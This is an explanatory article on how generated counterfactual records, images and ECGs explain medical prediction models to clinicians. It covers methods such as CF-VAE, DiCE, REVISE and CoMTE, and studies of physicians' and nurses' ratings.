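# Explaining medical AI models to clinicians with generated patient records, images and ECGs

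## What a generated example can tell a clinician about a model

Clinical prediction models take patient data, such as a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) or two days of vital signs, and return a diagnosis or a risk. Many are neural networks with millions of internal weights, and not even the engineers who trained them can tell from those weights why one patient scored high and another low. Even so, about 66% of physicians were using some form of machine learning in practice by late 2024, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026).

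Researchers in explainable AI try to account for a model's predictions without rebuilding the model. Their most common tools score how much each input, such as a blood pressure reading or a region of an X-ray, contributed to the prediction. Another approach is to generate an example in a format that clinicians read every day, such as a second X-ray of the same chest, altered until the prediction changes. This requires a classifier, which is the model being explained, and a generator, which is trained on patient data and produces the synthetic record, image or ECG.

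### What an attribution leaves out

An attribution scores each input value or image region by how much it contributed to the prediction. For images, software usually overlays the scores on the picture as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google, 2023) notes that a heatmap shows where an important feature is, but usually not its texture, shape or size. A bright patch over the heart would look much the same whether the classifier responded to an enlarged heart, a calcified valve or a pacemaker lead. *GANterfactual*, a paper on explanations for medical non-experts, argues that this leaves the hardest step to the user, who has to work out why the highlighted areas mattered.

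Colouring the regions that influenced a model is even less informative for skin photographs. Dermatologists reason in terms such as "atypical pigment network", and *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, points out that such features overlap in the same patch of skin or spread across the whole image. Colouring a region cannot separate them. The highlighted location may also be unreliable. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study that compared seven saliency methods with human experts on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from X-rays, and concludes that the methods were not ready for use.

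### Counterfactuals and prototypes

A counterfactual is an altered version of a patient's data that receives a different prediction from the classifier. The standard formulation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a law journal article about European data protection rules. In its opening example, a bank rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. The applicant learns something usable without needing to know the model's weights. The paper also demonstrates the method on a small neural network that predicted diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage. The explanation for one woman was that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her plasma glucose had been 158.3 and her two-hour insulin level 160.5.

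A prototype is a real or generated example of what the classifier treats as typical of a class. It does not have to be based on the current patient's data. *MiMICRI*, a paper on heart imaging, mentions two related techniques, one that retrieves a similar case from the training data and one that displays typical image patches resembling the image in question.

Counterfactuals can also be shown as heatmaps. In *Development of a deep learning method to identify acute ischaemic stroke lesions*, researchers altered brain scans until the predicted probability of a lesion fell below 0.01, then coloured the points that had changed most. The heatmap shows where a scan changed but not how, which the reader could have seen in the altered scan.

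### Finding the nearest record that changes the prediction

Wachter and colleagues look for the altered record x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the patient's actual data. The function f is the classifier with its weights held fixed, so f(x′) is its output for the altered record, and y′ is the output the user asks about, such as a probability of 0.5. The squared term penalizes outputs that differ from y′. The distance d grows as x′ moves away from the real patient, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. In practice, the search gradually raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. It also starts from several random points, which may lead to different answers, and users can be given the whole set.

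An invented model with two inputs shows how this works. It estimates the log-odds that an intensive-care patient will need a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, as

0.08 × (100 − systolic pressure) + 0.04 × (heart rate − 80)

Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L), and the model flags a patient when the log-odds reach zero, which is a probability of 0.5. A patient with a systolic pressure of 110 and a heart rate of 90 has log-odds of −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4 and a probability of 0.40, so the model does not flag the patient. The two terms already form an attribution, measured against a reference patient with a pressure of 100 and a heart rate of 80. Pressure lowered the log-odds by twice as much as heart rate raised them. The terms don't show how far this patient's measurements would have to change for the model to flag the patient.

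Either lowering the pressure to 105 or raising the heart rate to 100 would do it. The clinician sees one or the other depending on d. Suppose the standard deviation across all patients is 20 for pressure and 15 for heart rate. The table shows three candidate records measured in these standard deviations.

| Altered record (pressure, heart rate) | Probability | Scaled changes, added up | Scaled changes, squared and added up |
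|---|---|---|---|
| 105, 90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 110, 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.444 |
| 105.6, 91.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.055 |

The same classifier can be given different explanations, depending on how the search measures change. Minimising the sum of the changes gives an explanation that alters pressure alone, whereas minimising the sum of their squares alters both pressure and heart rate a little, because squaring penalises one large change more than two small ones. The result also depends on how the changes are scaled. On a ward where pressure had a standard deviation of only 5, the move to 105 would count as 1.0, and the search using the simple sum would return the heart-rate explanation instead.

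The weight λ also affects the result. With the simple sum as distance and λ at 1, the unaltered patient's penalty for missing the target is only 0.01. Any change would add more to the distance than it would remove from the penalty, so the search returns the original record. At λ = 100 that penalty is 0.97, and the minimum shifts to a pressure of about 105.6, just short of the flag.

Wachter and colleagues encountered the distance problem with real data on law students, using a network that predicted first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. They looked for changes that would lower one strong student's prediction to average. Plain squared distance gave an answer that changed the student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, which no student can have. They then added up absolute changes, dividing each by the median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a value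 and the median, which outliers barely affect). The grade average then did not change, and the exam score fell from 48 to 32.4. They recommend this distance as a first choice.

They also warn that when a counterfactual leaves a feature such as race unchanged, this is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant. The 105 answer above, for example, does not include heart rate, although the model uses it.

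### The model, the disease and the treatment

"At a heart rate of 100 the model would have flagged this patient" describes the model, but it is easily mistaken for a claim about the patient. Describing how the same patient would look without septic shock requires a counterfactual of the disease, based on knowledge of how the illness changes blood pressure, pulse, temperature and blood chemistry together. Whether slowing the heart with a drug would spare the patient a vasopressor is a question about a treatment effect, which the invented model cannot answer. Its heart-rate coefficient may only reflect that very sick patients tend to have fast hearts, and slowing a heart that is beating fast to maintain blood pressure could do harm.

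The formula does not address these gaps. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the variables as independent and assumes no causal model, and they suggest that a causal version might eventually help doctors choose an intervention. Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals*, also caution that the factors their method changes need not be causal. In an extreme case from Lang and colleagues, make-up in photographs of the outer eye was correlated with a classifier's prediction of low haemoglobin. Removing the make-up might change the prediction, but it would not treat anaemia.

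In theory, one could test a counterfactual by altering the real object to match it and seeing whether the object's true class changes. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* raises this possibility but acknowledges that it is hardly ever practical with patients.

### Validity, plausibility, sparsity and faithfulness

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several criteria, and the names recur from paper to paper:

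- Validity: the altered data really do change the classifier's prediction. Running the classifier again is enough to check this.
- Plausibility: the example could belong to a real patient.
- Sparsity: few features differ from the original. Nagesh and colleagues want this because every extra change adds to the physician's mental load.
- Faithfulness: the differences on display are the ones that move the prediction.

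A counterfactual can do well on one of these and fail badly on another. When Nagesh and colleagues applied an earlier method, DiCE, to a vasopressor model, the method produced a record in which oxygen saturation fell from 98 to −98 and heart rate from 60 to −60.

The invented patient shows why it is hard to have all four properties. Moving the systolic pressure from 110 to 105 is valid and sparse, but a clinician may dismiss the change because two readings taken minutes apart can differ by that much. If the clinician asks for a clearer case, with a probability of 0.9, and only the systolic pressure changes, it must fall to about 77. If the record also lists a diastolic pressure of 80, the systolic value is then below the diastolic, which is impossible. A generator trained on real patients would avoid this by changing the values together, perhaps to 86 over 55 with a heart rate of 107, which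 also gives 0.90. The record is then believable but no longer sparse. It is also not quite faithful, because diastolic pressure is not in the model and a clinician who took it for part of the reason would be mistaken.

DeGrave and colleagues addressed this last fault by training their generator to change an attribute only when the change moves the classifier's output in the desired direction. Applying the same rule strictly to the invented patient would leave the diastolic pressure at 80 and bring back the impossible reading. Which fault is worse probably depends on the user, since an engineer looking for errors in a classifier can tolerate an odd-looking record more easily than a doctor on a ward round can.

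### Three kinds of generator

The formula is enough for two numbers, but an X-ray has a vast number of pixels, and an unrestricted search tends to find adversarial changes, which are too faint for anyone to see. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals would not be reliable for images until researchers could better describe what real images have in common. Generators learn such a description from data. Most of them use a latent space, a compressed numerical representation from which the generator rebuilds an example. A small change in the latent space therefore gives something that still resembles a patient.

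A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a record into a small cloud of points in the latent space, with a mean and a spread, and the decoder rebuilds a record from a point in the cloud. Training reduces the squared difference between the record and its reconstruction. It also reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the cloud departs from a standard bell curve. Keeping the clouds close to that curve leaves few gaps between them, so points between them also decode into credible records. Nagesh and colleagues extend this training objective to reward records that flip the model's prediction with few changes. VAEs are quick to run, but their images tend to be blurred.

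A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns latent numbers into an image, and the other learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generated images are usually sharp, but a basic GAN has no encoder, so it can generate images of invented patients but can't reconstruct a particular patient's image. Lang and colleagues added an encoder to StyleGAN2, a GAN in which single latent coordinates often control separate visual attributes. They also trained it to preserve the classifier's output, because an ordinary GAN may never learn to generate the subtle features a classifier relies on.

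To build a diffusion model, engineers add noise to real images in many small steps and train a network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new image. To make a counterfactual, engineers can add a limited amount of noise to the patient's image and use the classifier to guide the network as it removes that noise. The images are often excellent, but each one takes many passes through the network.

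Whatever the type, the generator is imperfect, so a difference between the original and the altered image may come from the generator rather than the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues guard against this by comparing two generated images, one that the classifier rates benign and one it rates malignant. Any distortion that the generator adds to both images then doesn't show up as a difference between them.

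### The ladder of evidence from clinicians

Whether any of this helps clinicians is a matter for experiments, and these differ a good deal in how much they demand.

The most basic test is whether doctors can tell generated examples from real ones. In *Finetuning of GLIDE stable diffusion model for AI-based text-conditional image synthesis* (2023), a dermatologist sorted real and generated close-up images of skin lesions with 96% accuracy. The same dermatologist named the type of lesion correctly in 89% of the generated images but only 40% of the real ones, perhaps because the generator produced textbook cases. Experience may not help doctors spot generated images. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists looked at one generated image of vitiligo, a disease that leaves pale patches, alongside three real ones. Residents identified the generated image more often than senior colleagues did,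 though a single image is weak evidence. Neither task depended on a diagnostic model's predictions, and even a perfectly lifelike image can misrepresent what a classifier responds to.

At the next level, experts rate plausibility, meaning whether the example could be a real patient and whether the change makes medical sense. Three physicians did this for Nagesh and colleagues without knowing which method had made which record. DiCE's records had all flipped the prediction, but on average the physicians accepted fewer than half of them, so ratings can catch implausible records that pass a validity check. But ratings are biased against some accurate explanations. If a classifier responds to eye make-up, a faithful counterfactual will look medically absurd, and an expert may mark it down for that reason.

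Brown and colleagues used questionnaires to ask 39 nurses and physicians about trust and understanding, and they warn that self-reports do not always match objective measures. Critics of explainable AI had expected this mismatch. In 2021 Babic and colleagues coined the term "ersatz understanding" for the effect of after-the-fact explanations, which leave the decision to the black box but make users wrongly feel that they understand it better. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises their argument. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, cautioned against requiring clinical models to be explainable. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, grant that such explanations are no "silver bullet" but maintain that they remain useful.

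Part of this criticism does not apply to counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the classifier can run it on the altered record and confirm the new prediction, whereas many other explanations rest on a simplified approximation of the model. But a clinician may still infer the wrong rule from the example. A researcher can test for this by showing the clinician a new patient and asking them to predict the model's output. Someone who had seen the counterfactual with a pressure of 105 might conclude that the invented model flags everyone at or below 105. They would then wrongly expect a flag for a patient with a pressure of 104 and a heart rate of 84, for whom the model returns 0.46.

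A clinician could pass that test and still treat patients no better. At the highest level of evaluation, researchers therefore record clinicians' actual decisions with and without the explanation, and count the cases where the model was right separately from those where it was wrong. Following the model when it is wrong is called overreliance. Brown and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations led to worse decisions when the prediction was incorrect.

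More trust is therefore not in itself a good result. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients and wrong about 20. Without explanations, clinicians decide correctly for 72 of the 80 and 12 of the 20, or 84 in all. With persuasive explanations, they follow the model more often and decide correctly for 78 of the 80 but only 4 of the 20, or 82 in all. A questionnaire would show the gain in trust, but not that the number of wrong predictions clinicians act on has doubled from 8 to 16. If they had instead been correct for 7 of the 20, the total would have risen to 85, and a single accuracy figure would have hidden the five extra patients for whom they followed a wrong prediction.

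## Altered vital-sign records in intensive care

Doctors in intensive care often talk about measurements as trends. Nagesh and colleagues noticed that the physicians they worked with justified decisions by describing what would have happened under a different trend, for example that a patient would have left the unit if the blood pressure had been stable. The team built CF-VAE, a variational autoencoder that turns a patient's record into such a counterfactual.

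The study's classifiers use 48 hours of data to predict whether a patient will need a vasopressor or, in a separate task, a ventilator in the next 24 hours. The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of about 53,000 anonymous patients at a Boston hospital. Each record contains six vital signs, the patient's age and gender, and the drugs, fluids and breathing support given so far. The researchers were interested in "home hospital" programmes, in which a doctor visits once a day and patients who might deteriorate suddenly between visits have to stay on the ward. They acknowledge that intensive-care patients are not candidates for such programmes, but chose MIMIC-III so that other teams could repeat the work.

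The classifiers were right about 83% of the time on both tasks when each vital sign was reduced to a straight line with a slope and an intercept. Keeping the hourly values instead raised accuracy to 90% for vasopressors and 91% for ventilators. In one example, the classifier predicted that a patient would not need a vasopressor. CF-VAE produced a record in which the systolic pressure fell from 100 to 70 over the two days and everything else stayed the same.

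### The loss, one term at a time

While CF-VAE trains, the classifier's weights stay fixed. CF-VAE adjusts its own weights to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + KL + λ_cf · CE + λ_s · ‖x − x′‖₁

where x is the patient's record and x′ the counterfactual. The first two terms are those of an ordinary VAE: the squared reconstruction error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which keeps the latent space free of gaps. CE is the cross-entropy, here −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the opposite class. It is 2.3 when p is 0.1, 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 0.1 when p is 0.9. The last term adds up the absolute changes, and the two λs are weights.

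To show what each term in the loss does, the researchers created 4,000 artificial data points with two features each and trained a small neural network to classify them. They drew arrows from a sample of the points to their counterfactuals, then added the loss terms one at a time.

With cross-entropy alone, most arrows crossed into the other class, but they were very long, and many ended far outside the region that held data. Cross-entropy keeps shrinking as the classifier becomes more certain, so a more extreme point always scores better.

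Adding the reconstruction error shortened the arrows. Almost all the counterfactuals now lay in a thin band along the decision boundary, because this term pulls each point back towards where it started. In a hospital these would be borderline patients, who poorly illustrate what the classifier detects. Many arrows also ran diagonally, so both features had changed.

The Kullback–Leibler term spread the counterfactuals out and moved some of them away from the boundary, probably because the encoder now produces a cloud of points for each record, and part of a cloud centred on the boundary would fall back on the wrong side. The arrows stayed diagonal until the researchers added the sum of absolute changes. Most then ran roughly parallel to one axis, for the same reason that the simple sum altered only the blood pressure of the invented patient in the previous section.

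The demonstration doesn't test CF-VAE without the cross-entropy term. No other term involves the classifier, so without cross-entropy CF-VAE would return a record close to the patient's own, usually with the same prediction.

The sparsity term had a similar effect on hospital data. One patient's counterfactual changed systolic pressure, temperature and respiratory rate without the term, but only systolic pressure changed much when the term was included. The terms also conflict with each other. When the researchers switched sparsity off and raised λ_cf from 1 towards 100,000, more counterfactuals flipped the prediction, but they became less like real patients.

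### Three methods that search for each patient separately

Once trained, CF-VAE produces a counterfactual in a single pass that takes about a millisecond. Earlier methods run a new search for every patient.

DiCE, described by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches directly over the input values. They designed it to give people several options at once, such as different ways to qualify for a loan. The search starts from random values and follows the classifier's gradient. The penalty for missing the target class drops to zero once the probability of that class passes about 0.73, so the search isn't pushed toward extreme values just to make the classifier more certain. A second penalty grows with distance from the original, and a bonus increases with the differences among the examples. For two examples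 a distance d apart, the bonus is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if d is 1. Nearly all of DiCE's examples were valid on data about income, loans, credit and bail, with five to 20 features.

None of these terms measures whether a record resembles a real one, so DiCE could return the fall in oxygen saturation from 98 to −98 mentioned earlier. If the record stores saturation as a straight line, the slope is only about −4 points an hour, which can look plausible even though it produces an impossible value over 48 hours. DiCE has an optional final step that resets features to their original values as long as the prediction stays flipped, but it considers only small differences and would not correct a fall of 196 points.

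*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) presents REVISE, which moves the search into the latent space of a VAE. REVISE encodes the person's record, takes small gradient steps, decodes the result and stops when the classifier changes its prediction. The output should look like a real record, but this isn't guaranteed. In the paper's credit example, REVISE proposed a customer whose most recent bill was 2,060 but whose largest bill in six months was only 1,549.

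On the intensive-care data, most REVISE searches never reached the other class. Nagesh and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation failing to converge. An ordinary VAE arranges patients by overall similarity, so many steps through its latent space may not change the classifier's output. CF-VAE includes the classifier's output in its training loss, and as λ_cf increased, patients who needed the treatment separated in the latent space from those who did not.

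Native Guide, introduced in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020), builds counterfactuals from real series, without a generator. It starts from the most similar series in the other class, called the nearest unlike neighbour. It uses an attribution method to find the neighbour's most influential stretch, then pastes it over the same stretch of the patient's series. If the prediction does not change, it pastes in a longer stretch. In the worst case it pastes in the neighbour's entire series, so it always returns a valid counterfactual. Delaney and colleagues also tried DiCE on their data, but it did not produce diverse counterfactuals in a reasonable time, which they attribute to the large number of values in a time series.

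Native Guide can create abrupt jumps where one patient's data give way to another's. In an example from Nagesh and colleagues, the heart rate drops from 150 to 50 at such a point. They think the method could work for ECGs, its original setting, where a short event often decides the class and one heartbeat can replace another. Vital signs are different because a slow decline over two days may matter more than any single hour. Native Guide also treats a brief change as sparse, even if it affects every vital sign.

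Several later methods also borrow or alter short stretches of a time series. In *Improving Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification Models in Healthcare Settings*, Han, Henderson and colleagues build counterfactuals from subsequences that distinguish the classes and add a check for realism. CONFETTI, from *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025), accepts a neighbour only if the classifier is sufficiently confident about its class, and stops if it finds no such neighbour. The survey *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) lists others, including one applied to the survival of cardiovascular patients in intensive care. The next section covers CoMTE, another time-series method, because Brown and colleagues tested it with nurses and physicians.

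### Validity and the physicians' ratings

Nagesh and colleagues compared CF-VAE with DiCE and REVISE, but left REVISE out of the three physicians' blind ratings because it failed so often.

| Method | Valid, ventilator | Valid, vasopressor | Plausible and relevant, ventilator | Plausible and relevant, vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-VAE | 90% | 85% | 60% | 73% |
| DiCE | 100% | 100% | 40% | 23% |
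| REVISE | 25% | 19% | not rated | not rated |

Native Guide was tested separately on the hourly data and reached 100% on both tasks. An hourly version of CF-VAE reached 95% on the ventilator task and 96% on the vasopressor task. The physicians did not rate Native Guide.

The sample was small. Three physicians each judged ten counterfactuals per method and task, for 120 ratings in all, so each percentage in the last two columns is based on 30 ratings. For vasopressors, the physicians accepted CF-VAE's counterfactuals in 22 of 30 ratings and DiCE's in 7, a difference too large to attribute to chance. For ventilators, they accepted 18 and 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

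A statistical check of plausibility also favored CF-VAE. The researchers estimated how common each kind of record was among the training patients, and only 2% of DiCE's counterfactuals scored higher than CF-VAE's. CF-VAE had an advantage on this test because its training rewards resemblance to those patients.

DiCE could score 100% on validity and still do badly with physicians because a classifier returns a probability for any numbers, including ones no patient could have. The invented vasopressor model from the previous section would give log-odds of 16, or near certainty, for a patient with a systolic pressure of −100 and a heart rate of 80. That record would pass a validity check. CF-VAE's loss keeps its altered records close to those of real patients, and for some patients there may be no small, believable change that flips the prediction.

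The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DiCE, which lets users set a permitted range for each feature. A range of 0 to 100 would have ruled out the negative oxygen saturation, and Nagesh and colleagues do not mention setting one. But ranges apply to one feature at a time, so they would not stop diastolic pressure from rising above systolic. They also would not make oxygen saturation a sensible reason to give a vasopressor.

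### When the sensible explanation is the wrong one

The physicians judged plausibility and relevance together. They accepted a counterfactual if it convinced them that the prediction would be reversed for such a patient. Nagesh and colleagues define relevance as changing the measurements that bear on the task, such as oxygen saturation and respiratory rate for a ventilator. Their example of an irrelevant change is one to bilirubin, a liver test.

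That definition is medical, but the loss contains no medical knowledge. Its cross-entropy term rewards any change that shifts the classifier's output. Those changes will be medically relevant if the classifier has learned roughly what doctors know. But if it has picked up a quirk of the data, physicians may reject a counterfactual that accurately shows what the classifier relies on, as they might in the eye make-up example. A team that chose its explanation method by physicians' relevance ratings could therefore end up with the method that best hides the classifier's faults.

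The ventilator classifier's inputs included whether the patient had already been on a ventilator. When the researchers retrained it on hourly data without that history, its accuracy fell from 91% to 83%. (Leaving out earlier vasopressor use made almost no difference to the vasopressor classifier.) For some patients, the most faithful counterfactual may therefore delete earlier hours of ventilation. A physician might well prefer a version with falling oxygen and faster breathing, though it would reveal less about the classifier.

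Nagesh and colleagues also include a counterfactual they call a mistake. The original patient needed a vasopressor, and the altered version, which supposedly did not, had a lower systolic pressure. Doctors give vasopressors to raise blood pressure, so the change is in the wrong direction. The researchers say that CF-VAE sometimes fails to flip the prediction and that the classifier itself can be wrong. Running the classifier on the altered record would help to distinguish these explanations. If the prediction did not change, CF-VAE had failed. If it did, the next step would be to restore the original pressure and leave everything else altered. If the prediction then flipped back, the classifier was using low pressure as evidence against needing a vasopressor, at least for this patient, and the counterfactual would be useful because it revealed that flaw. A classifier could plausibly learn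 such a pattern from patients whose pressure looked normal only because they were already on the drug.

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) measured this conflict directly in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, though on housing, credit and image data. They used three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7. The classifier labelled all three results as 7s with high confidence, yet the images looked nothing alike. The REVISE image was the most convincing, but some of its realism came from the VAE.

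Their faithfulness test compares counterfactuals with what the classifier itself has learned about a class. They start from random inputs and repeatedly nudge them towards higher classifier scores for that class, adding a little noise at each step. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its distance from the resulting samples, and its implausibility is its distance from real examples of the class. They also built ECCCo, a method that searches for counterfactuals without a separate generator and favours inputs that the classifier scores highly. The table gives their results on California housing data, where lower is better in both columns.

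| Classifier | Method | Implausibility | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural networks | REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary neural networks | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | REVISE | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE's examples were much more plausible but less faithful. This trade-off almost disappeared for networks that had learned what realistic data look like. ECCCo had an advantage in faithfulness because it optimises nearly the same score that the test uses. Even so, the second pair of rows suggests improving the classifier instead of the explanation. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) does this by using faithful counterfactuals during training to make the classifier's counterfactuals more plausible.

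Clinicians' reactions to a surprising explanation can still be informative. Experts consulted for *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) objected when changes did not match the known location of a heart attack, but they also said some unexpected regions contained subtle features they might have missed. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* defines plausibility as agreement with the clinician's mental model and warns against adding the scores for different clinical attributes into one total. By that standard, the CF-VAE study should have asked about plausibility and relevance separately, because an impossible record is always a fault in the explanation, whereas an irrelevant change may be a fault in the classifier.

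### Health records since 2025

Since the CF-VAE study in 2023, researchers have tried newer generators and language models. Much of this work still reports validity and sparsity and involves clinicians only a little. *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways* reports that every counterfactual flipped the prediction of a model for high blood sugar, changing two features on average. It treats these figures as signs of clinical validity, although DiCE also had perfect validity in the intensive-care study. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) likewise looks for the smallest set of changes that would reverse a sepsis prediction.

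The simplest way to keep DiCE from producing impossible values is to set permitted ranges. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (2026) does this for the blood tests throughout its DiCE analysis, partly because a 2025 review had described clinical validation with such ranges as an open problem.

*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate counterfactuals for a classifier and tests the method on four popular tabular datasets. Two days of vital signs would be harder to generate, since each value also has to fit with the values in the hours before and after it.

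Language models can be asked to explain their predictions in the same format, for instance by stating that they would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested such statements on tabular data. The models' counterfactuals nearly always flipped their predictions, but the changes were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little to flip the prediction. *DeVisE* (2025) edits one clinical variable at a time in patient records and measures how a language model's predictions of death and length of stay respond, so it does not rely on the model's own account.

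Explanations based on small changes can be unreliable when measurements are noisy. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues tested several leading time-series methods in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) and found that the resulting counterfactuals were highly sensitive to random noise. A doctor could therefore get a different explanation for a patient whose condition had not changed.

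Some researchers also use "counterfactual" for generated records that do not explain a classifier. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) simulates how COVID-19 admissions might have gone if a patient's characteristics had been different. The researchers did not simulate alternative treatments, which they say would require robust causal modelling. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) generates altered records as extra training data. One licensed expert and several language models tried to distinguish 50 of these records from 50 originals. The language models were right between 50% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is evidence that the records are realistic, but the test did not involve using them to understand a prediction.

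## Nurses and physicians compare explanations of ward deterioration alerts

The physicians who rated CF-VAE's records compared counterfactuals only with other counterfactuals. To compare counterfactuals with other kinds of explanation, Brown and colleagues (preprint, July 2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five high-risk patients and explained each alert in three ways, with an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule.

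The alerts came from a long short-term memory network (LSTM) that estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. An LSTM processes a patient's record in time order and carries information forward from earlier measurements. The team trained it on 284,302 adult admissions at the University of Chicago between 2016 and 2022, using 55 vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. They defined "high risk" as a predicted risk at or above the 95th percentile.

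### Borrowing measurements from another patient

The counterfactuals came from a method called CoMTE. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (Ates, Aksar and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for engineers who monitor supercomputers, where one record can contain hundreds of time series. In one example, a classifier had detected a memory leak. CoMTE changed the label to "healthy" by replacing two of the record's 839 series with the same series from a healthy run, so the engineers had only two graphs to look at.

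On a ward, the replacement series come from another patient, the donor. The altered record is

x′ = (I − A)x + A·x_d

where x is the patient's record, x_d is the donor's and I is the identity matrix. A is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each feature taken from the donor and a 0 for each feature left alone. CoMTE looks for the fewest 1s that move the classifier's output past a threshold. With 55 features there are about 36 quadrillion combinations, too many to check, so Ates and colleagues describe a greedy search:

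1. Replace one feature with the donor's entire series, run the classifier, and undo the change. Do this for every feature.
2. Keep the replacement that improved the output most.
3. Repeat with the remaining features until the output crosses the threshold.
4. Try other donors and return the best result.

Brown and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of risk and drew the donors from a random sample of 100 training patients. Suppose this threshold is a risk of 10% and an invented patient has a risk of 24%. The table shows the predicted risk after each replacement from one donor.

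| Feature taken from the donor | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered oxygen | 16% | already replaced | already replaced |
| Respiratory rate | 18% | 12% | already replaced |
| Heart rate | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Systolic pressure | 21% | 14% | 11% |

The search keeps the donor's oxygen, then the respiratory rate, then the heart rate, and stops at 9%. It could miss a smaller set of replacements because it never tries heart rate and respiratory rate without oxygen. Replacing just those two might have been enough if the classifier reacted strongly to them together.

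Ates and colleagues use real series because invented ones might break physical limits. This guarantees that each borrowed series is possible, but the combined record could still have a systolic pressure below the diastolic. *M-CELS* (2024) raises a different objection, that CoMTE makes too many changes because it replaces whole series. A counterfactual that alters only four features may still alter every measurement of those four. (A later section covers UniCoMTE, a related method for ECGs.)

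### What the clinicians saw

Sixty-two people at two academic health systems started the survey and 39 finished it, taking 48 minutes on average. Those who finished were 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who did not give a role. The researchers created the five cases from real high-risk records, altering 10% of the time points in 10% of the features so that the patients looked sicker. A clinician on the research team checked that the altered records were realistic.

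For each case, participants learned that the model had identified the patient as high risk, then looked at a table of 13 features and ranked the five they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order, and could revise their ranking after each. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), they also rated whether the explanation had increased their trust in the model's predictions, whether it had improved their understanding of the model, and whether they understood the explanation itself.

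In the preprint's example, the attribution was a set of graphs with a red bar at each time point to show its importance. The method used, Integrated Gradients, compares the patient's record with a baseline record and scores how much each value moves the prediction away from the baseline's. The delivered oxygen 25.8 hours after admission stood out, with a score 4.5 standard deviations above the average. Delivered oxygen, also called FiO2, is the percentage of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, which is 21% in ordinary room air.

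The counterfactual consisted of four graphs, each showing the patient's real measurements as a blue line and the replacement values as a dotted red line. With a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, less delivered oxygen and a higher systolic pressure, the patient would have dropped below the 95th percentile.

The third explanation came from Anchors, which looks for a short list of conditions that almost guarantee the prediction. Here the conditions were lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours and, at 25.8 hours, delivered oxygen above 21, a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. If these held, changes to the rest of the record were unlikely to bring the patient below the threshold.

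### A small lead for attributions

Attributions scored highest on every measure. The last two columns give their lead after the researchers adjusted for the case, the order of the explanations and differences between participants.

| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rules | Adjusted lead over counterfactual | Adjusted lead over rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.17 (P = .007) | 0.21 (P = .001) |
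| Understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.18 (P = .010) | 0.18 (P = .009) |
| Understanding of the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.23 (P = .001) | 0.22 (P = .003) |
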